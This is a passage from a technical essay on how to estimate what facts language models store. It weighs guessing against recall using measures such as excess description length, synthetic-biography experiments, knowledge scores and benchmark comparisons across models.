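Much of the prediction also seems to depend on familiarity with the subject. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to names and nouns, the classifiers kept 54–75% of their advantage over chance on factual questions. A model may recognise Dante's name, and so be likely to answer questions about him correctly, without storing the fact needed for a particular question.

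The 5% doesn't correct the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their classifier compares different answers to the same question, so an easy question or a familiar name can't by itself raise the correct answer above the others. Researchers could test their result in the same way by training one classifier on Gemma's activations and another on Llama's, then having both rank the same candidate answers. If Gemma's classifier ranked the true answers higher than Llama's did, mainly for facts that Llama lacks, it would be hard to attribute the difference to name cues or tidy wording, since both classifiers could use those. If the two did equally well, the models might store the same facts, or the classifiers might have learned the same cues. Telling these explanations apart would require a network that can't store the facts.

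## Measuring how much the training examples taught

Training a network that can't store the facts shows how far the examples alone can raise a score. Researchers can also measure how much information a model takes from the examples during training. If it needs only a few bits from them to start answering correctly, the answers were presumably already in its weights.

### Counting the bits

Donoway and colleagues call their measure excess description length, or EDL. They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers, and she sends them to Bob one at a time, encoded using the model's current predictions. If the model gives an answer probability $p$, sending it takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so less likely answers take more bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies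 stay identical and the next answer usually takes fewer bits.

If the $i$-th answer costs $\ell_i$ bits when Alice sends it, there are $n$ answers, and an answer to a new question costs $L_{\text{test}}$ bits on average once training is over, then

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

Suppose the model gives four answers probabilities of 1/16, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. Alice needs 4, 2, 1 and 1 bits to send them, or 8 bits in total. If the final test loss is 0.5 bits per answer, four new answers would take 2 bits, so the EDL is 8 − 2 = 6 bits. The 2 bits are uncertainty that remains after training, and the 6 bits measure what the model learned from the examples that also helps with new questions.

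The EDL depends on the training method. With a lower learning rate, the model improves more slowly and more of the answers take many bits to encode, so the EDL can be higher even if the final model is equally good. Comparisons therefore need to use the same training method throughout.

### Random labels, rules and formats

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases. In one, a random draw assigns each example one of $k$ labels. Every label costs $\log_2 k$ bits before training, and new labels cost just as much afterwards, so the EDL is zero however long the model trains. It may memorise the training labels, but they don't help with new ones. (Hewitt and Liang's random tags were different, because each word kept its tag. A classifier that memorised the tags would do better on new sentences, so its EDL would be positive.)

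In another case, one example settles which rule applies. Suppose a model considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts an example's label. The model gives this label a probability of 1/8, so encoding it takes 3 bits, even if the only possible labels are "yes" and "no". Donoway and colleagues say that a label can add at most the logarithm of the number of possible labels, here 1 bit, but that limit holds only on average, because an unlikely label takes more bits. Either way, the label takes few bits, and the model then needs fewer bits for every later question.

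They use the question "What is 2 + 2?" to explain why a few examples can bring out an ability. A model can reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example may be enough to show which one the tester wants.

Examples also teach format. If every answer has to begin "The answer is", these words raise the loss on the first few examples, and the loss then falls quickly as the model learns them, even if it learns nothing else. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits for the answer itself. This matters for facts too, since much of GPT-OSS-20B's improvement from training on quiz questions came from learning the expected form of answer.

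### The proposed signatures

From these cases and their experiments, Donoway and colleagues derive several ways to tell elicitation from teaching:

| Measurement | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example, as the number of examples grows | falls throughout | may rise before it falls |
| Total EDL compared with the improvement | small | large |
| Bits per trained parameter beyond which training a few parameters falls behind training all of them | about 0.01–0.1 | about 1 or more |

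EDL per example may rise during training because a task can require several concepts. A model that has seen only three of ten necessary concepts still fails on most new questions, so it learns more from the next few examples than from the first few. Once it has seen all ten, further examples add little.

The best evidence for the signatures comes from an experiment that changed what a model could already do. Donoway and colleagues first trained a model on multiplication in one notation, then measured EDL on a related task. They report that the earlier training made the later training look like elicitation instead of teaching, and reduced the amount of information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and reasoning, and finds that a single example can sometimes bring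 out much of a model's best performance. These are mostly skills that apply to many questions, unlike a stored birthplace, which is useful only for questions about one person.

### Training only a few parameters

Another way to limit what a model can learn from examples is to let training change very few of its weights, or parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, measures how much this recovers of the performance gap between the pretrained model and one trained with all its parameters free to change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If a model scored 20% before training and 80% after full training, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 50%.

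The recovered share grows with the number of parameters along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The paper offers this relationship as "a potential route" for telling elicitation from teaching. Its parameter counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters or a better training method might need fewer.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* how much the training method matters. They trained just 13 parameters (26 bytes) of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model's score rose from 76% to 91% when training rewarded correct final answers, but only to 83% when it learned to imitate worked solutions. They suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

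Some of the 15-point gain may not involve reasoning. Morris and colleagues quote another team's results, in which the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, so their own 76% may partly reflect how they posed the questions or read the answers.

A small number of parameters can also store many guesses. If each takes 16 bits, 100 parameters can store 1,600 bits. Specifying a majority answer takes about 14 bits, as we saw for prompts, so the majority answers for all 41 LAMA relations would take about 570 bits.

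### "The answer is usually French"

EDL has the same problem with facts. Suppose a model stores nobody's native language and initially gives each of 16 languages the same probability, so every answer costs 4 bits. In the examples and the test set, 60% of people speak French, and the rest are evenly divided among the other 15 languages. A model that learns these proportions, and nothing about any individual, has a loss of

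$$0.6\log_2\frac{1}{0.6}+0.4\log_2\frac{15}{0.4}\approx 2.5\text{ bits}.$$

If the model learns them all at once after ten examples, it uses 1.5 excess bits on each of those ten and none afterwards. The EDL is therefore 15 bits, whether there are 20 examples or 1,000. The model's score rises from about 6% to 60% because it now answers "French" for everyone.

The model retrieved no stored facts, yet the result looks like elicitation by two of the proposed signatures. The total EDL is tiny compared with the improvement, and the EDL per example falls steadily beyond ten examples, from 0.75 bits with 20 examples to 0.015 with 1,000.

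Real elicitation can have a far higher EDL. Suppose a model stores everyone's birthplace but initially gives 200 cities equal probabilities, so its loss is 7.6 bits per answer. If it needs 50 examples to connect the question with what it stores, and its loss then falls to 0.1 bits, the EDL is $50\times7.5=375$ bits. That is 25 times the EDL of learning to answer "French", even though the birthplaces were in the weights from the start, so a tester who relied on EDL alone would get the two cases the wrong way round.

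EDL measures how much predictions improve, and Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may come from "exploitation of statistical regularities". A low EDL shows that the model needed little information to improve, but that may be because the answers followed a simple pattern.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a quantity that includes the missing comparison. They let $C(T_\delta)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches score $\delta$ on task $T$, and $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ the length of the shortest program that does so with access to a model's weights $\theta$. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

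$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta).$$

A program that always answers "French" scores 60% and is equally short with or without a model, so this difference is about zero at that score. In mathematics, by contrast, Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo3 to 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), and it is hard to imagine a program that short solving word problems without a model. When they adapted a smaller Olmo3 with random weights, its best score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. On a test of following instructions, however, the random network reached 26.6% and the pretrained one 68.5%, so a good score on that test needs a larger correction for what the training examples taught.

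Nobody can compute either length exactly. Finding a program gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't estimate the length without a model because it is so hard to find. For facts, a tester could at least try simple predictors. The Naive Bayes classifier reached 59.6% on "member of", so if a short program raised a model's score to 60% on that relation, that would be weak evidence of elicitation.

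Another useful comparison is to give the same examples to different models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but had little or even negative effect on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions. The solutions alone therefore can't explain the gain. The larger model may already have had the ability, or it may learn more from the same examples. Examples that taught a simple rule, such as "answer French", would probably help all three models.

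### Facts made independent by construction

A more thorough solution is to use facts with no regularities to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented a population in which one person's facts don't help predict another's.

They generated 100,000 people with random names and drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer independently, with every option equally likely. The work city was an exception, because it was always the location of the employer's headquarters. Since the names were also random, they gave no clue to the answers. This makes it possible to calculate the guess rate instead of estimating it:

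| Attribute | Possible answers | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 0.0015% |
| University | 300 | 0.3% |
| Employer | 263 | 0.4% |
| Birth city | 200 | 0.5% |
| Field of study | 100 | 1% |
| Work city | depends on the employer | 13.7%, by always answering New York |

Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 people. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of them, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. Only exact matches counted as correct. The fine-tuning could teach a model what the questions meant and what form the answers should take, but the model could learn facts about the people in the test only from the biographies.

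*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses an adapted version of the biographies, partly because no fact in it follows from any other, so recalling an answer can't be confused with inferring it. In the original set, a model that has learned someone's employer might infer the city where they work.

EDL would also be more useful on independent facts like these. If a model doesn't store them, the answers behave like random labels, so once it has learned the format and the list of options, training on some answers can't reduce the number of bits needed to encode the others. Any further reduction for the people in the test set would have to come from what the model already stores about them.

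### Memorised but out of reach

A model with 124 million parameters was trained on one biography per person, with the attributes always in the same order. Given the preceding words, it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. But after fine-tuning, it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the test people correctly. Many of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name and which it got right 33% of the time. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies, did not do meaningfully better.

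The result changed dramatically when the biographies varied:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the test people |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, with its sentences in one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, with its sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The average guess rate across the six attributes is about 2.7%, so correcting the best score for guesses lowers it only from 96.6% to about 96.5%. The corrected score is a lower bound on what the model knows, because the tester knows that the examples can't supply the answers.

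Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers on the failing model's activations at different points in a biography to see where it kept its facts. From the activations before the birth city, a classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time, hardly better than chance. Just before the employer's name, accuracy was nearly 100%. The model seemed to have linked the employer to all of the preceding text, such as a birth date followed by a particular university, rather than to the person's name. In a model trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, classifiers identified all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text.

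If reciting the biography counts as storing its facts, the first model stored nearly everything ($K\approx1$) but had a recall rate of only about 0.1. It would pass a test that supplies the original passage, like that of Calderon and colleagues. Yet it couldn't answer ordinary questions, even after fine-tuning on examples about 50,000 other people. So even when a model can complete the sentence a fact came from, a better prompt may not recover that fact.

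Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixing the questions about half the people into the training text from the start. The model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. They compare this to studying for a test, because the model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. Web pages contain plenty of questions and answers, so training on them may be closer to this mixed training than to separate stages of reading and questioning.

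### From invented people to natural text

These experiments show that a language model can memorise facts but be unable to answer questions about them. Lack of capacity didn't cause the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which is about 250 million bits for the smaller model here. The five independent attributes need about 47 bits per person, or less than 5 million bits for the whole population.

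Varied wording probably also helps models trained on natural text. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the work with biographies written by Llama, which are less uniform than sentences from templates, and found similar effects. On the web, many pages describe a famous person in different words, while an obscure person may appear on a single page. This could make obscure facts harder to recall, as Calderon and colleagues argue, though their evidence was weak.

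The difference between famous and obscure people may be smaller than this suggests. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Correct answers about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies hadn't changed. When Llama wrote the biographies, correct answers rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Because the facts were independent, the celebrities' biographies contained no information about the original people. They must have changed how the model stored or retrieved facts about people in general. Adding ordinary English text instead of celebrities didn't have this effect, so a model may answer better about an obscure person only if it was also trained on similar texts about better-known people.

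These effects are unlikely to be the same size in other models. The 9.7% score came from a small model trained for hundreds of passes on the same text, which had extremely little variety. The training task matters too. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network to fill in hidden words, as BERT does, it answered well about birth dates and fields of study but poorly about most other attributes, even with varied biographies. They think it learned to predict "Bellevue" from the neighbouring "WA" instead of from the person's name. LAMA accepts only single-token answers, so this problem may affect BERT's scores there less.

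The near-zero guess rates don't carry over to real facts either, because real facts have many regularities that make them easier to guess. Exact birth years and arbitrary codes are closer to independent, but they cover only a small part of the knowledge people want to measure in a model.

A tester who can train a model further could apply the design to a model trained on natural text. The tester would invent people, draw their attributes at random and train the model on the biographies of only half of them. The score on the people left out would measure the guess rate directly, even for a tuned prompt. The score on the people included would show how well the model recalls facts it learned from those biographies, but not how well it recalls facts from its original training, where they may have appeared in quite different forms.

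## What scores show about single facts, model comparisons and missing knowledge

The methods so far estimate what share of a set of facts a model stores. People also use probe results to claim that a model knows a particular fact, that one model knows more than another, or that a model doesn't know something. Each of these claims depends differently on the recall rate and the guess rate.

### Whether a model knows a particular fact

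Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one test and declines to answer it in another. The correct answer may have been a guess, so a tester has to show that the model knew the fact before concluding that it withheld the answer.

In the two-error model, stored facts contribute $Kr$ to the score and guesses contribute $(1-K)g$. The probability that a correctly answered fact is stored is therefore

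$$P(\text{stored}\mid\text{correct})=\frac{Kr}{Kr+(1-K)g}.$$

If a model stores 30% of the facts and recalls 80% of those, the probability that it stores a fact it has answered correctly is 53% with a guess rate of 0.30 and 97% with a guess rate of 0.01. One correct answer is therefore close to conclusive for a fact that is hard to guess, such as an arbitrary code, but leaves the odds barely above even for one that is easier to guess, such as a person's native language.

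These figures are averages over a test set. How strongly a correct answer suggests that the model knows a single fact depends on how easily it could have guessed that answer. Jean Marais's name suggests that his native language is French, so a correct answer about him is almost no evidence of knowledge. A correct answer of French for Daniel Ceccaldi is much better evidence, because his name suggests Italian. A tester could estimate the guess rate for one person by asking the same question about many invented people with similar names and counting how often the model gives the same answer.

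A second correct answer, to a reworded question, would raise the 53% to 75% if the two answers were independent. But guesses based on names tend to stay the same when the question is reworded, so the second answer may add no evidence.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, propose a score for single facts that corrects for some guesses. It compares the probability of the right answer with what the probability would be if the prompt left out the relation or the subject. For a subject $s$, a relation $\rho$ and an object $o$, the score is

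$$\text{KaRR}=\sqrt{\frac{P(o\mid s,\rho)}{P(o\mid s)}\cdot\frac{P(o\mid s,\rho)}{P(o\mid \rho)}}.$$

Suppose a model gives "playwright" a probability of 40% after "Shakespeare worked as a". The average probability of "playwright" is 5% over prompts about Shakespeare's other relations, such as "Shakespeare married a", and 1% over prompts about other people's work, such as Dante's. Dividing 40% by each average gives ratios of 8 and 40, and the score is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{320}\approx18$. If the model gave "playwright" the same probability for everyone, the second ratio would drop from 40 to 1.

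This removes credit for answers that the wording suggests, but not for answers that the name suggests. Suppose a model stores nothing about Marais and gives "French" 90% because of his first name, compared with 30% for other people and 10% for other relations. The score is still $\sqrt{3\times9}\approx5$. Dong and colleagues try to limit such effects by using several names for each subject. For example, Alpaca-7B correctly gives Shakespeare's job as playwright, but gives "boatman" for his nickname, the "Swan of Avon". The model may only have failed to connect the nickname with Shakespeare, so this error doesn't show that it lacks the fact.

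Saynova and colleagues use a stricter test to find clear cases of recall. The answer must be correct and stay among the model's top three across at least five paraphrases. Their filters must also detect no hint in the subject's name or the prompt's wording, and the subject's Wikipedia page must have enough readers for the model to have probably memorised the fact. Across seven relations, only 191 facts passed for GPT-2 XL and 601 for Llama 2 13B, though facts that failed may also be stored. The filters for hints reduce the guess rate, while the popularity requirement selects facts that are more likely to be stored.

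However, to show that a model is withholding a fact, a tester has to show both that the model stores the fact and that it could have produced it in the situation where it didn't. Allen-Zhu and Li's model could recite biographies but couldn't answer questions about them, so it wasn't withholding the answers. Good evidence that a model could have answered would be that it reliably answers the same question when the tester removes only the suspected reason for withholding.

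### Definitions of knowledge from philosophy

So far, the question has been whether a fact is in the weights. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, work out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would require of a language model:

| Definition | What the model needs, besides the statement being true |
|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence in the statement and everything that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it |
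| Justified true belief | High confidence and a justification, such as sound reasoning or a training text that states the fact |
| Intellectual virtue | High confidence that results only from aiming at the truth |
| Useful prediction | Probable true belief in the statement and in relevant facts that follow from it |
| Knowledge as a basic notion | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" |

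They find that most factual probing loosely treats knowledge as true belief or useful prediction. But a LAMA-style probe accepts a correct answer to a single wording of a fact, without checking anything that follows from that fact.

Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses have fur. But it answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals by the true-belief definition. It does know this by the useful-prediction definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right. It also knows it by the justified-belief definition, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals despite their unusual features.

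The true-belief verdict seems too harsh. Many people would say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't, but we would still say that these people know a platypus is a mammal. A tester also can't test everything that follows from a statement, so the result depends on which consequences the tester chooses to check.

A model can also pass a test of related facts by making educated guesses. If it infers from Marais's name that he spoke French, it may also correctly infer that he was a French citizen and lived in France.

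Asking a model to justify its answer can help if the justification shows how the model reached it. "Jean is a French name" would show that the model guessed from the name. But a model can write a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how it produced the answer. Tracing the answer to a training text is more promising, provided that the tester shows that the text influenced the answer. Finding the text isn't enough, because BERT's training text probably stated almost every fact in LAMA, including those BERT got right by guessing.

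The definition based on intellectual virtue excludes lucky answers most directly. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers could apply it by examining the inside of the network to distinguish recall from guessing, as Saynova and colleagues have since tried to do. In a survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with this definition.

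The "knowledge bank" idea is the closest to a stored fact, and it did worst, with 84% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists disagreeing. So even good evidence that a fact is in the weights would not persuade most of these respondents that the model knows it. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes.

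### Whether one model knows more than another

Comparisons might seem safer than claims about single facts, because a bias that affects both models should cancel out. It does if the two models have the same recall rate and the same guess rate. The difference between their scores is then

$$A_1-A_2=(r-g)(K_1-K_2).$$

If $r$ is greater than $g$, the model that stores more facts scores higher, even if guesses inflate both scores. But the difference in scores is smaller than the difference in stored facts. With $r=0.8$ and $g=0.3$, a ten-point difference in stored facts becomes a five-point difference in scores.

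If two models have different recall or guess rates, the one that stores fewer facts can score higher. Suppose one model stores 30% of the facts, with a recall rate of $r=0.8$ and a guess rate of $g=0.30$. It scores 45%. Another model stores 40% and has the same recall rate, but its guess rate is only 0.10, so it scores 38%.

Similarly, the version of BERT-base that Poerner and colleagues gave vectors instead of names tied with the ordinary version on the full test but scored eight points higher on LAMA-UHN.

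They and Jiang and colleagues also tested ERNIE and KnowBert, two versions of BERT that other teams had trained further with vectors for people, places and things:

| Test | BERT-base | ERNIE | KnowBert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, hand-written prompts | 31.1 | 32.1 | 26.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues, weighted prompts | 39.6 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Poerner and colleagues, all facts | 29.2 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
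| Poerner and colleagues, LAMA-UHN | 20.2 | 24.7 | 24.6 |

With better prompts, ERNIE's lead over BERT grew from 1.0 to 4.2 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that effective prompts make the differences between good models clearer. The prompts could instead have given ERNIE more information than BERT, since the team tuned the prompts' weights on example facts. But ERNIE's lead also grew from 1.2 to 4.5 points on LAMA-UHN, where the team did no tuning, so ERNIE plausibly stores or recalls more than BERT.

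With hand-written prompts, KnowBert trails BERT by 4.9 points in Jiang and colleagues' test but leads by 2.5 points in Poerner and colleagues' test, although the facts are nearly the same. Jiang and colleagues noticed that their result also disagreed with the one KnowBert's developers reported, and suggested that this was because the developers had allowed answers of several tokens. That can't explain the disagreement with Poerner and colleagues, who also used LAMA's single-token answers. Poerner and colleagues put the questions in lowercase to match KnowBert's training and used a slightly smaller vocabulary, and the two teams may also have tested different versions of the model. Whatever the reason, a five-point gap was not enough to establish which model stored more.

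The wording of a prompt alone can change how models rank. Cao and colleagues compared four models using several prompts with the same meaning, and the ranking changed with the prompt on 96.88% of the relations. Across four prompts for "owned by", three different models ranked first and three different models ranked last.

They also tested whether BERT outscores GPT-2 because of its design or because it was trained on Wikipedia, which GPT-2's training text left out. BERT-large scored 39.1% and a medium-sized GPT-2 scored 22.6%. After further training on about 99,000 sentences from the Wikipedia passages behind LAMA, the models scored 42.5% and 33.1%, so the gap shrank from 16.5 points to 9.4. The original BERT-large may still have stored more of these facts than the original GPT-2, but the original gap is weaker evidence that BERT's design is better at storing facts.

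BERT-large's score fell to 33.1% after training on the same amount of general web text instead. So little text probably didn't erase that many facts. The training may mostly have changed which words BERT predicts in a sentence, and this would change its recall rate.

### Comparing current models on facts that are hard to guess

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reduces lucky guesses by using obscure facts with many possible answers. The benchmark has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. Many ask for the year an institution was founded. Li estimates that these questions have about 500 plausible answers. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's subfield and one related paper, system, institution or co-author. A correct subfield alone earns half credit.

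Li compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with their sizes, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores ($R^2=0.910$). This makes sense if larger models have room for more facts.

Li's selection of questions probably strengthened this relationship. Li used six models of increasing size to set each question's level, and dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a larger model got wrong and a smaller one got right, which favours questions on which larger models do better. Li checked the relationship by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its size from the others, but this doesn't remove the bias, because the questions stay the same. However, scores on SimpleQA, which another team built, followed size almost as closely ($R^2=0.904$), though only for ten models.

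Li then used the relationship to estimate the effective size of models whose developers don't publish it:

| Model | Score | Estimated size, in trillions of weights | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 | 1.5–15.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 | 1.1–11.2 |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so the two-point lead is very weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is the larger model. The lead also doesn't show which model stores more facts, because hard-to-guess questions reduce differences between the models' guess rates but not between their recall rates.

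Differences in refusal rates can change scores substantially, because the benchmark gives a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and the later Claude Sonnet 4 only 51.1%, but the later model refused 85% of fifth-level questions and the earlier one 15%. Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8. These scores would imply that the later model is less than a fifth of the size of the earlier one, but Li attributes the fall mainly to more frequent refusals.

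A setting can also change a model's score without changing its weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned before answering. By Li's calibration, this increase would make the model look about twelve times as large.

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) name a subject and ask the model for every fact it knows about that subject, rather than choosing particular questions. They measure accuracy, the share of the model's statements that Wikipedia or other web pages support, and coverage, the share of facts from those sources that the model's statements include. Their main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model needs both high accuracy and high coverage to score well.

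They compared three models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.286 | 0.378 | 0.374 |
| Medium | 0.377 | 0.403 | 0.404 |
| High | 0.438 | 0.398 | 0.384 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came last at low effort and first at high effort. It returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects at low effort, compared with 15 at high effort. Its coverage rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, but its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 76.9%, so it also made more claims that the sources did not support.

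Scores also depend on how the request is made, and the best format varied by model. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.114 when asked for all its facts at once and 0.198 when asked first for relevant relations and then for the facts about each one. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored highest with the single request.

Models also differ in how readily they guess. Giordano and Razniewski tested models on 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Gulf of Varennes". GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. A model that makes up facts about an invented gulf will probably also guess about a real one it has never read about, and some of those guesses will be right.

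To show that one model stores more facts than another, a tester could measure each model's guess rate on invented subjects and compare the models under several wordings and settings. A lead that holds across these changes is better evidence than a larger lead under one prompt, though one model may still be better at answering every version of the question without storing more facts.

### Whether a fact is missing

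The probability that a model stores a fact it got wrong is

$$P(\text{stored}\mid\text{wrong})=\frac{K(1-r)}{K(1-r)+(1-K)(1-g)}.$$

With $K=0.3$, $r=0.8$ and $g=0.30$, this is 11%. Out of 1,000 facts, the model gets 550 wrong and stores 60 of those. The table shows what happens when the rates change but the model still stores 30% of the facts:

| Recall rate | Guess rate | Stored, if the answer is right | Stored, if the answer is wrong |
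|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 97% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 81% | 28% |

Making the facts harder to guess greatly strengthens the evidence from a right answer but barely affects the evidence from a wrong one. In the last row, a wrong answer lowers the probability that the model knows the fact only from 30% to 28%. A recall rate of 0.1 is plausible, since Allen-Zhu and Li's biography model had roughly that rate. Testers of ordinary models usually don't know the recall rate.

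It is even harder to show that a model knows nothing about a topic. If a model gets 20 facts wrong and each independently has an 11% chance of being stored, there is a 90% chance that the model stores at least one of them.

The same uncertainty affects claims that a developer has removed facts from a model. Suppose the facts can't be guessed, and the score falls from 24% to 2.4% after the attempted removal. The share of facts stored may have fallen from 30% to 3% with the recall rate still at 0.8, or the model may still store all 30% with a recall rate of only 0.08. Researchers who test this kind of removal, called unlearning, retrain the model on some of the removed facts and check whether other, independent facts come back, to distinguish these cases. If they do, the model must still have stored them, because the retraining couldn't have supplied them. If they don't, removal is more likely,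 though another method might still recover them.

Refusals are harder to interpret than wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer more of the questions than Claude Sonnet 4, so Li thinks Claude Sonnet 4 may still store many of the facts it refuses to give. Li acknowledges that this is "not directly measurable" from the refusals. The two models may also store different facts.

Giordano and Razniewski make a similar inference about GPT-5.4. It returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. They suggest that it had the knowledge but abstained, perhaps because of safety training. But people were also the worst category for DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout, so the people in the test may be obscure. Direct questions about the 32 people would be a better test, especially if the answers were hard to guess.

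The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are better evidence because they compare one model at low and high effort. It returned nothing for 90 subjects at low effort, but must have returned some statements for at least 75 of them at high effort. Some of those statements may be guesses, but an empty list was clearly not reliable evidence that the model stored nothing.

Low coverage is not good evidence of missing facts either. Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models, and none covered more than 35% of the reference facts. But they said in the prompt that 5 or 10 facts might be enough for a less popular subject, while the reference collection had about 110 facts per subject. Asking for longer lists raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 20.7% to 27.4%, although its accuracy fell.

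The best evidence that a fact is missing often comes from the model's training history rather than its answers. A model can't have stored the result of an election held after its training ended, even if it names the winner correctly. For older facts, a tester needs to know the recall rate. Adding invented biographies to the training text can help to estimate it. If the recall rate were 0.95 and the guess rate 0.01, a wrong answer would leave only a 2% chance that the fact was stored, provided that the model recalls its original facts as well as the invented ones.
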